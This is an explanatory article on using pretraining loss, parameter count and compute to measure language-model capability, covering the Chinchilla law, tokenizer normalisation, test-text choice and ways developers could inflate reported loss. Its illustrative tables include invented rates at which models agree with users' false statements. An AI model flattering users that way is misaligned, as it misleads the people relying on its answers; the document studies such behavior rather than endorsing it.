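# Pretraining loss, parameter count and compute as measures of capability for predicting model behavior

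## Parameters, compute and pretraining loss as measures of capability

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means better prediction. It comes from pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training. Developers have tracked it for years, mostly for engineering purposes.

Researchers who study whether more capable models flatter their users more, or lie less, plot the behavior against a measure of capability, usually parameter count or training compute. Pretraining loss is a candidate to replace both, because developers can reach the same loss with models of very different size and cost. If behavior follows loss, a graph against size groups together models that have different losses and therefore behave differently. The question moved beyond the research literature in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's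 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using loss to compare AI developers and to inform shared safety standards.

### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which turned 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

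In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a stretch of text. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to answer questions or decline requests. Those habits come from post-training, which is everything developers do to a base model afterwards, such as training it on example conversations or using reinforcement learning to reward good outputs.

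In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training gives it access to that knowledge. Pretraining loss measures only the base model, so it misses what post-training adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of capability gains to post-training, though it notes that more pretraining compute still helps.

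Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Count each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives the words these probabilities as they come up (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 2.996 |

The four logarithms average 2.303, which is the model's loss on the sentence in nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^2.303, or 10. This corresponds to the same average uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity", the term in OpenAI's charts, is another name for the loss. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 would have a loss of 2.13 on the sentence and a perplexity of 8.4.

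Developers do the same calculation over a large body of held-out text, which is text kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, reports that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.02 makes each correct token only about 2% more probable, but this compounds over a document of 1,000 tokens to make the whole document almost 500 million (e^20) times more probable.

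### Parameters, training tokens and compute

The internal numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters, and their count, N, is what people usually mean by the size of a model. The number of tokens in the training run is D. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations the run takes, and a rule of thumb ties it to the other two:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Kaplan and colleagues derive the factor of 6 by counting the operations needed to train on one token. In a model with N parameters, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, or about 2N operations in total. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs around 42 billion operations per training token.

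These quantities are all less definite than they look. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into the lists of numbers that the network works on, but later studies did. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the two conventions. Mixture-of-experts models run only part of the network on each token, so a model can have over a trillion parameters and still take little compute to train for its size. It's not obvious which of its parameters to count.

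### The Chinchilla law and two models with the same loss

The best-known formula connecting size and data to loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the final losses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

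E is the lowest loss any model could reach, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. Even an ideal predictor can't know whether somebody really likes chocolate or cheese. The next term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Both shrink as N and D grow, and together they make up the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions.

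Because there are two penalties, a developer can trade one against the other. Take a small model with a great deal of training text and a model ten times larger with much less:

| | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.183 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.148 | 0.247 |
| Loss | 2.02 | 2.02 |
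| Compute (6ND) | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.34 × 10²³ |

The two models have the same loss, but they differ by a factor of ten in parameter count and a factor of 1.6 in compute.

Developers have built both large models trained on relatively little data and small models trained on a lot. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the best ratio for a fixed training budget is around 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now deliberately go far beyond that ratio, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) compares a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens to one with 5.4 billion parameters trained on 367 billion tokens. Both reach a loss of 2.13, but if users then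 put 200 billion tokens through the model, the smaller one takes 2.6% less compute for training and use combined. Because developers weigh training and running costs differently, parameter count becomes a less reliable guide to loss.

Models trained with equal compute can also differ in loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and more than four times the text. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and about 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla also did significantly better on a large range of tests. The two models are therefore equal when ranked by compute, and Gopher ranks well ahead by parameter count despite being the weaker model.

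Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the formula fits them poorly with its published constants. Part of the error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting program had also stopped too early. Their own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the two models in the table no longer have equal losses, but 2.065 and 2.028. The large model now needs only about 160 billion tokens to match the small one, and training it takes 0.8 times the small model's compute.

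This limits how much the example can show, as does the fact that both models lie outside the range of the original experiments, which stopped at 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Whatever constants are used, many combinations of model size and data give the same loss under the formula. The value of E, the loss floor, is less certain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the smaller runs and gets about 1.91. A measured loss of 2.02 would then be 0.33, 0.20 or 0.11 above the floor, depending on which estimate of E is used. This uncertainty complicates plotting behavior against reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor.

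All of this holds for one recipe, that is, one set of choices about data, tokenizer, architecture, optimizer and training schedule. A different recipe has different constants, so the same N and D give a different loss. Recipes have improved a lot, and this probably weakens compute as a measure of capability more than the trade-off between size and data does. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. McCandlish's point was that people tend to overestimate this figure, as an observer would have done by inferring it from the models' capability. An estimate of their capability based on the actual compute would have been too low.

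### The claim under test

If you already know a model's pretraining loss, would knowing its parameter count, training compute and recipe help you better predict its behavior?

In its strong form, the claim for loss is that it would not help at all. Statisticians describe this as screening off: once the loss is fixed, the other facts carry no further information about the behavior. In symbols,

$$P(\text{behavior} \mid L, N, C, \text{recipe}) = P(\text{behavior} \mid L)$$

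On a graph, every model from every developer would then fall on a single curve, apart from measurement noise. Under the weak form, loss only has to predict behavior with smaller errors than size or compute does, and the other facts may still improve the prediction.

One pair of models with equal loss and reliably different behavior is enough to disprove the strong form for that behavior. The weak form can hold despite any number of such pairs, as long as behavior scatters more when plotted against parameter count or compute than when plotted against loss. The weak form can also hold to different degrees, and it may well hold for arithmetic but not for honesty.

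People usually cite *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues, as evidence for the strong form of the claim. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, saved copies about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. For each set, the three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. Another 28 small models, each trained from scratch on between 33 billion and 500 billion tokens, gave much the same results. All these models shared one body of text, one tokenizer and one architecture, so the results support the claim about model size and amount of data, for test scores, but don't show whether the training recipe matters. Du and colleagues also checked Meta's Llama models, which used a different recipe, and found that most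 of the points for Llama's four sizes share a trend. This shows agreement within a second recipe, but not whether the two recipes share one curve.

Mathematically, two models can have the same pretraining loss and be good at different things. Du and colleagues point out that a model's score on a question depends on the probability it gives to one particular answer, whereas pretraining loss is an average over every token in a large body of text. If nothing else about a model, such as its parameter count or training compute, helps predict its scores once its loss is known, that is an empirical finding about how these models learn.

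A family of models trained with one recipe and a constant 20 tokens per parameter cannot show whether parameter count, compute or loss best predicts behavior. Each model size in the family has exactly one compute budget and approximately one loss, so a behavior that changes smoothly with any of the three measures changes smoothly with all of them, and the choice of axis only stretches or compresses the plot. Separating the measures requires models that vary in their ratio of tokens to parameters or in their recipe. The cleanest design is the equal-loss comparison, which tests whether behavior changes when loss is held fixed and something else varies.

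Post-training complicates this, because most of the behavior people worry about is that of finished models, not base models. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight reasoning models kept improving on benchmarks over time even at a fixed base-model perplexity, about half as fast as the best such models improved overall. The strong form therefore looks false for finished models and benchmark scores. A defender could restrict it to base models, or to models with the same post-training.

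### Four demands on a capability axis

Even if loss predicts behavior well, it has to be usable, and four demands matter most.

A measure should mean the same thing when different developers report it. Operations can be counted the same way everywhere, but compute doesn't measure capability consistently if one developer gets far more out of each operation than another. Loss depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, an objection that Don't Worry About the Vase raised in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, gives the example of Anthropic's tokenizer, which cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That alone lowers the loss per token, though developers can correct for it. Within one setup, at least, the choice of test text may matter less than the objection suggests, since Kaplan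 and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of text differed from loss on the training distribution by a roughly constant amount.

A measure of capability should predict what models can do. This covers two abilities. The measure can rank existing models correctly, so that you can tell roughly what a model can do from its loss, or it can predict what the next model will do at a loss nobody has reached before. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast the strength of a model after its pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Don't Worry About the Vase quotes an objection from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Both can be right, because people can forecast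 that a model will be stronger without knowing whether it will be able to break into a bank.

For safety work, a measure is more useful the earlier it is available. A developer chooses the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D before training starts, and so knows the compute in advance. Loss is nearly as good, because formulas like the Chinchilla law can estimate it beforehand and the developer can check it throughout the run. Scores on demanding benchmarks mostly have to wait until post-training, when the model learns to follow instructions.

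Last, the measure should be hard to manipulate. This hardly matters in a research paper, where there is little motive to cheat, but it matters a great deal if regulators or developers set a limit on the measure, as some proposed in late 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman commented on Davidmanheim's post that perplexity is very easy to game, because a developer could surely make it worse while barely hurting the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible metrics are easier to game, but conceded that deliberately worsening perplexity on a known dataset would be trivial.

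A composite of benchmark scores, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is an alternative to loss that also reflects post-training. The research group Epoch AI estimates the ECI from many tests. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to IQ: modeling assumptions set the intervals, so ten points low on the scale need not represent the same amount of ability as ten points high up. Similarly, nobody knows how much ability a drop of 0.1 in loss represents. The shape of a curve on any of these graphs therefore depends on the scale of the axis, and a straight line can bend when one plots perplexity instead of its logarithm. It is safer to ask whether two families of models lie on the same curve, because rescaling the axis does not change the answer.

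### How the axis can change the conclusion

The following numbers are invented. Three developers, A, B and C, each train models of three sizes, and a researcher measures how often each model agrees with a user's false statement.

| Parameters | A: loss | A: agrees | B: loss | B: agrees | C: loss | C: agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.60 | 20% | 2.30 | 35% | 2.30 | 20% |
| 10 billion | 2.30 | 35% | 2.10 | 45% | 2.10 | 35% |
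| 100 billion | 2.10 | 45% | 1.95 | 52% | 1.95 | 45% |

Model families A and B agree with the user equally often at equal loss, 35% of the time at a loss of 2.30 and 45% at 2.10. B looks worse when models of the same size are compared, by 15 points among the smallest and 7 among the largest, because its models reach a lower loss at a given size, perhaps by training on more text. A's models should reach the same rates once their losses fall, so searching B's training data for something that teaches flattery would be wasted effort.

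A and C show the opposite pattern. Their models flatter at the same rate when matched by size, so a researcher who compared them that way would report that the trend holds across developers. When matched by loss, C's models flatter less than A's, by 15 points at a loss of 2.30 and by 10 points at 2.10. C's recipe may reduce flattery at any given level of capability, in which case A should copy it. Or flattery may depend on size and have little to do with loss, in which case C's recipe deserves no credit. The table is consistent with both explanations. Testing them would require using C's recipe to train two models of different sizes to the same loss, by giving the smaller one more text. If the larger model still flattered more, size would affect flattery in a way that loss doesn't capture.

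## How pretraining loss is measured and compared across models

A developer can compare the losses of its own models fairly easily, because it can run them all on the same text with the same tokenizer. Comparing models from different developers, or models that one developer built years apart, is harder because the measured loss depends partly on choices unrelated to the model's quality. Some of these choices can change the loss by more than a year of progress does.

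The measurement applies the calculation for the chocolate sentence to a whole test text, in five steps:

1. Choose a text that the model did not train on.
2. Split it into tokens with the model's own tokenizer.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each token.
4. Add up the negative logarithms.
5. Divide the total by the number of tokens, or by the length of the text in bytes.

With logarithms to base 2, the total in step 4 is the smallest number of bits in which someone who has the model could store the text and later recover it exactly, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*. The technique of arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of this minimum on long texts, and Greene uses it to compress several datasets with the predictions of Qwen3, a family of open models. A model with a lower total is therefore a better file compressor. Pachocki also thinks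 of pretraining as training a compressor whose intelligence the later stages harness.

### Loss per token and bits per byte

The trouble starts when one divides the total by the number of tokens, because tokenizers differ in how much text they put into a token. Suppose that two models read the same file of 12,000 bytes (in English text or code, a byte is usually one character):

| | Model A | Model B |
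|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Tokens in the file | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 nats | 0.80 nats |
| Total loss | 2,700 nats | 3,200 nats |
| Size of the compressed file | 3,895 bits | 4,617 bits |
| Bits per byte | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Model B has the lower loss per token, but storing the file with it takes about 19% more bits. Its tokens are shorter, so each one is easier to predict on average, but the file contains more of them.

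The last row of the table corrects for this. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

L is the loss in nats per token, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. For model A, the formula gives 1/4 × 0.90/0.693, or 0.32. The formula works because a text contains the same amount of information however it is divided. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) uses this fact to convert between bits per byte and perplexity per word. The total loss can also be divided by the number of words, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a testing tool that reports both measures. But dividing by words requires people to agree on what counts as a word, while the number of bytes in a file is not in dispute.

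Two models' losses are comparable only if both models read exactly the same text. The One Billion Word benchmark, which researchers used widely in the 2010s, replaces some rare words with a placeholder for "unknown". A model gets full credit for predicting the placeholder without having to predict the original word, so its score is not comparable to that of a model that read the original sentences. The mix of languages also affects loss per byte. A Hindi letter takes three bytes in UTF-8 and an English letter takes one, which makes Hindi look easier per byte than it is per letter.

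A common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than equally good OpenAI models, because Anthropic's tokenizer uses more tokens per word. Davidmanheim raised this objection to Pachocki's proposal. Three defenders of the proposal, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers is not hard. Davidmanheim accepted that the wording left room for an adjustment, but thought a good-faith attempt at a common rule shouldn't leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

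Anyone who knows the number of tokens and bytes in the test text can easily convert loss per token to loss per byte. But outsiders can't count either one if the text is private, as OpenAI's is, so the developer has to publish the loss per byte or the ratio of tokens to bytes.

OpenAI also changed its own tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o used its successor, o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. Don't Worry About the Vase passes on a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary generally splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. If the new tokenizer needed 3% fewer tokens for OpenAI's test text (an invented figure), a loss of 0.90 would become about 0.93 with no change in how well the model predicts the text. That increase is larger than the 0.022 by which OpenAI's loss fell in a typical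 year before 2026.

An uncorrected tokenizer change could have hidden a year or more of progress around GPT-4o, in the long flat stretch of the chart. The same problem could have caused the steep fall that began in early 2026 only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again, because GPT-4o came out nearly two years earlier.

Anthropic's published curve has the same problem when compared with OpenAI's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Jared Kaplan as saying that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, since each company uses its own data and units. Strictly, the slopes are not comparable either, because a fall of 0.05 nats per token is 0.018 bits per byte for a tokenizer with 4 bytes per token and 0.024 for one with 3. It is safer to compare whether and when each curve bends.

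### What bits per byte does not correct

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte is not independent of the tokenizer, although researchers often say it is. They collect eight papers and posts that make this claim or a similar one, and argue that all eight are wrong.

Their test uses models that have learned nothing. An untrained model gives roughly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, each one costs log₂ V bits, so

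$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 V$$

For models that give every token equal probability, a larger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens per byte but increases the loss per token. These effects don't cancel, so the models get different scores in bits per byte, though a neutral measure would score them equally. With a vocabulary of just the 256 possible bytes, the score is exactly 8 bits per byte. With 24,000 tokens that average 4 bytes each, it would be about 3.6. Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest score for English web text at a vocabulary of about 24,000. The minimum was at 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, and there was none for Chinese up to a million. Two tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text, so the method of building the vocabulary matters too.

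This shows that "independent of the tokenizer" is too strong, but the problem is less serious than it sounds when comparing finished models. A model with a loss of 0.9 nats per token is at roughly 0.3 bits per byte, so a head start of 0.88 can't last through training. The remaining difference reflects how well the model and its tokenizer together compress the text. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) takes the stricter view that the tokenizer is part of the model, and that even normalized scores are valid only between models that share one. That restriction makes sense when testing whether a new architecture helps, since a change of vocabulary could produce the same gain. It isn't needed when measuring how well a whole system predicts text, because the tokenizer can be counted as part of the system.

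Schaeffer and Koyejo's other result matters more for a capability axis. They took 85 versions of one network that another researcher, Meister, had trained on the same documents in the same order, each with a different tokenizer. If bits per byte tracked ability, the versions that compressed a benchmark's text better should also have scored better on the benchmark. The correlations were weak:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation of bits per byte with score |
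|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | grammar | +0.02 |
| MBPP | programming | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | programming | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | −0.30 |

A perfect relationship would give −1, because better models have lower bits per byte and higher scores. Even the GSM8K figure accounts for less than a tenth of the variation.

Part of the explanation is that bits per byte includes things that a test ignores. When a model has to produce the text of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, its loss in bits has two parts. The first depends on how likely the model is to answer with any of the listed options rather than other text, and the second depends on how likely it is to choose the right option among them. Accuracy depends only on which option it chooses. Schaeffer and Koyejo found, in 49 trained models with various tokenizers, that changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first part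 of the loss.

The 85 models, though, had almost the same architecture and the same training text, so they can't have differed much in ability. Their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as repeated runs would by chance, and correlations are usually weak in such a narrow range. Models that differ a thousandfold in compute differ far more in both loss and ability, and the tokenizer's effect would be small by comparison. The result suggests that small differences in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers are weak evidence of a difference in ability.

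Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all three of these properties: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two, which are the ones that matter for measuring how well models predict text. An alternative called unigram-normalized loss, which compares each token's probability with how common that token is, lacks the second. An earlier study reported a correlation of 0.989 between the two measures, but Schaeffer and Koyejo attribute this to a confounder and find a correlation of 0.057 without it.

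Step 2 introduces a smaller error. A tokenizer always splits "chocolate" the same way, say into "choc" and "olate", but the model also gives some probability to other splits that spell the same word. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) notes that this probability is lost because adding up all possible splits isn't feasible. Measured loss is therefore slightly too high, by an amount that can differ between tokenizers.

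### Which text to use

According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's chart shows the losses of 13 base models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord criticized the use of code because recent models are trained with more focus on it, so they should predict code better even if they have improved less at everything else. If Ord is right, the steep fall in loss since early 2026 partly reflects a change in what OpenAI's models are trained on. Ord also has a broader worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but calls it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

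Kaplan and colleagues found that losses on different kinds of text run roughly parallel, but they compared models trained on one mixture of text. Ord's criticism is about what happens when the mixture changes, so their finding does not answer it.

*Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports experiments that pretrain models on different collections of text and measure how closely the word frequencies in each collection match those in the benchmarks. Models scored higher when the match was closer. Loss should be at least as sensitive to this match as benchmark scores are, because a weak model's predictions depend mostly on which words are common.

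Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the test suite in *PALOMA* to cover many kinds of text, because developers commonly reported perplexity on one body of text as if it would carry over to others. They divided the text into domains, such as individual websites and online forums, and found that models trained only on Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web, fitted many of the domains inconsistently. The validation set for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also covers many kinds of text. According to *Byte Language Models*, it has 18,523 documents from sources that include web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit, Wikipedia and code.

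Ivanov also found some evidence against Ord's criticism: losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text correlate strongly across recent open-weight models. Ord could still be partly right about OpenAI, because the dispute is about how fast the losses fall, and two losses can correlate strongly across models that range from weak to strong even if one falls somewhat faster. OpenAI could largely settle the dispute by publishing the losses of the same 13 models on ordinary prose.

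The other danger in choosing a text is contamination, where some of the test text was in the training data. A model that has seen a passage many times can reproduce it, so its loss on that passage approaches zero whether or not it can predict new text. Developers try to filter out test material, but a search for exact matches misses copies with small changes. Every file in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, contains a marker string so that developers can recognize and exclude the file, but some of BIG-Bench still got into GPT-4's training data.

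Private text, such as a company's own code, avoids most of this, but nobody outside the company can use it or check what is in it. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code.

A public alternative is text written after all the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates when their training data ends), so none of them can have trained on it. This creates a milder bias toward newer models, however. A model whose data ends two years before the text was written will predict it less well than an equally capable model whose data ends two months before, because the older data lacks recent names, events and software libraries.

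Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could pretty easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies. They note that Pachocki lists the difficulty of comparing labs as one of four challenges for the proposal, but they don't consider it serious. They seem right about comparability. The third party wouldn't need new science, though it would have to keep the text secret, replace it from time to time and cover enough kinds of writing that no company's training mixture had much of an advantage.

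### Context and formatting

A model predicts a word better when it is given more of the preceding text, called its context. At the start of a document it has almost nothing to go on, but a thousand tokens later it can use the subject, the style and the names of the people involved. The measured loss therefore depends on how much context the model is given.

When a document is too long for the model's context, the evaluator has to split it. Using separate blocks is quick, but the model then predicts the start of each block without the text before it. The most accurate method advances one token at a time and always includes as much earlier text as will fit, but it requires running the model once for every token. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* recommends overlapping the blocks as a compromise. In its example, GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 19.44 on a set of Wikipedia articles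 with separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and about 16.4 when the blocks advance by 512 tokens at a time. The overlap lowers the measured loss by about 0.17 nats per token without any change to the model.

Newer models usually have longer contexts, and it isn't obvious whether evaluators should let them use the full length. If they can use it, part of their improvement in loss over older models comes from seeing more of the text. Using more text is a real ability, but it is different from making better predictions from the same text. Reporting loss at a fixed context length, and perhaps at several lengths, would separate the two.

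Formatting has similar effects. A code file is easier to predict if the model first sees the file's name and the other files in the same project, because many of the function names will already have appeared. Blank lines and license notices at the top of files are very easy to predict, so leaving them in lowers the average loss. Kaplan lists this among the weaknesses of using loss as the basis for a limit. In oaoage's summary, both the developer's training setup and the format of the evaluation can change the measured loss.

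### Why outsiders can rarely measure it

All of this applies to base models. One can run the same five steps on a post-trained model, but the result has a different meaning.

Post-training can make a model more useful while raising its loss on ordinary text, because it trains the model to produce what a user wants rather than to predict what people write. Suppose that in ordinary text a certain phrase is followed equally often by a correct statement and a common mistake. A base model that has learned this gives each a probability of 0.5, and its average loss at that point is 0.69 nats. Post-training then raises the probability of the correct statement to 0.99 and lowers that of the mistake to 0.01. The text still contains the mistake half the time, and the loss in those cases is now 4.6 nats, so the average loss rises to 2.3 nats.

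An outsider therefore needs access to the base model and to the probabilities it assigns to a text they choose. Open-weight models often provide both, since anyone can download them, but some developers release only the post-trained version. A model can also be too large to run. Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the available machine.

The loss of closed models used to be easier to measure. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 as a base model, and its interface returned log probabilities for text the user supplied. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a tool that used these probabilities to compute GPT-3's perplexity on any file. Companies now mostly sell post-trained models, and their interfaces generally don't return probabilities for the user's own text, so for the leading closed models the public depends on what the developers choose to report.

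### Raising measured loss on purpose

If a low loss brought restrictions, developers would have a reason to inflate the measured loss, which is easy in principle. Ivanov and Larsen and colleagues both give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to every token containing it. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single "zebra" in the test text makes the average loss infinite. The model could still write excellent code and prose using words without a Z.

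An infinite loss would fool nobody, but a developer could raise the loss by a believable amount. If a model's true loss is 0.70 and the developer makes it give one token in fifty a thousandth of the probability it should have, each of those tokens costs an extra 6.9 nats. This adds 0.14 to the average, so the reported loss becomes 0.84. The increase cancels most of a year's progress, even at OpenAI's fast 2026 rate. A developer could also flatten all the probabilities, so that the model seems less sure of everything. The most likely token would stay the most likely, so a model that always picks it would write the same text as before.

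Anyone with full access to the model could probably detect and undo these tricks, but an auditor who sees only the reported loss could not. Rescaling the probabilities reverses the flattening, and a little extra training on ordinary text would soon teach a model to use the letter Z. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors run a similar training pass to bring out abilities that a company has hidden, and that they also read the pretraining code and datasets.

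Changes that a developer might make for good reasons are harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues mention an unusual new tokenizer, and training data that worsens a model's perplexity in a way that further training can't easily reverse. They also mention training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text, instead of predicting the next token. A model trained to fill in gaps could understand text very well and still have a poor loss on next-token prediction, because it had not been trained to do it. Its loss would then be a misleading guide to what it can do, even if its developer had not cheated.

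## Emergent abilities plotted against loss

Losses are much easier to compare when one team trains all its models on the same text with the same tokenizer. Nearly all the research on loss and emergent abilities uses such models, so differences in text or tokenizer don't confound its results. However, the results may not carry over to models trained differently.

Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the term "emergent ability" in 2022 for an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They plotted test scores against model size and training compute. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

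The model size at which an ability appears can vary. Du and colleagues point out that a Llama model with 13 billion parameters beats GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, even though the Llama model took less compute to train. They attribute this to more training text and better filtering.

Thresholds can move a long way even within one recipe. Suppose that an ability appears whenever a model's loss falls below 2.2. Under the Chinchilla law with its published constants, three families of models that differ only in the amount of training text would gain the ability at these sizes:

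| Training tokens | Parameters needed for a loss of 2.2 | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 8.9 billion | 5.3 × 10²¹ |
| 300 billion | 2.5 billion | 4.5 × 10²¹ |
| 2 trillion | 0.93 billion | 1.1 × 10²² |

The threshold in parameters varies by a factor of almost ten and the threshold in compute by a factor of 2.5, while the threshold in loss stays the same. However, the example assumes that the ability depends on loss.

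### One curve for three sizes of model

Du and colleagues tested that assumption with their three main models, which read between 2.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens each. The 12 sets of questions cover six kinds of task, each in English and in Chinese:

| Task | English | Chinese | Scores as loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | rise from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | rise from the start |
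| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | rise from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | rise from the start |
| School and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | flat until about 2.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | flat until about 2.2 |

On the four sets in the last two rows, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they gradually improved. An MMLU question has four options, so chance is 25%. The linear correlation between loss and score is −0.96 to −0.99 on the eight easier sets. It is weaker on these four, at −0.83 to −0.90, as expected when scores stay flat at first and then rise.

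The four bends are in about the same place, which is surprising because the tests differ in language, subject and form of answer. Du and colleagues suspect that these tests behave differently from the other eight because they are harder. RACE, one of the eight, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, but it supplies a passage that contains the answer.

When the same scores were plotted against compute, the three models followed separate curves on most tasks, so loss predicted these models' scores better than compute did.

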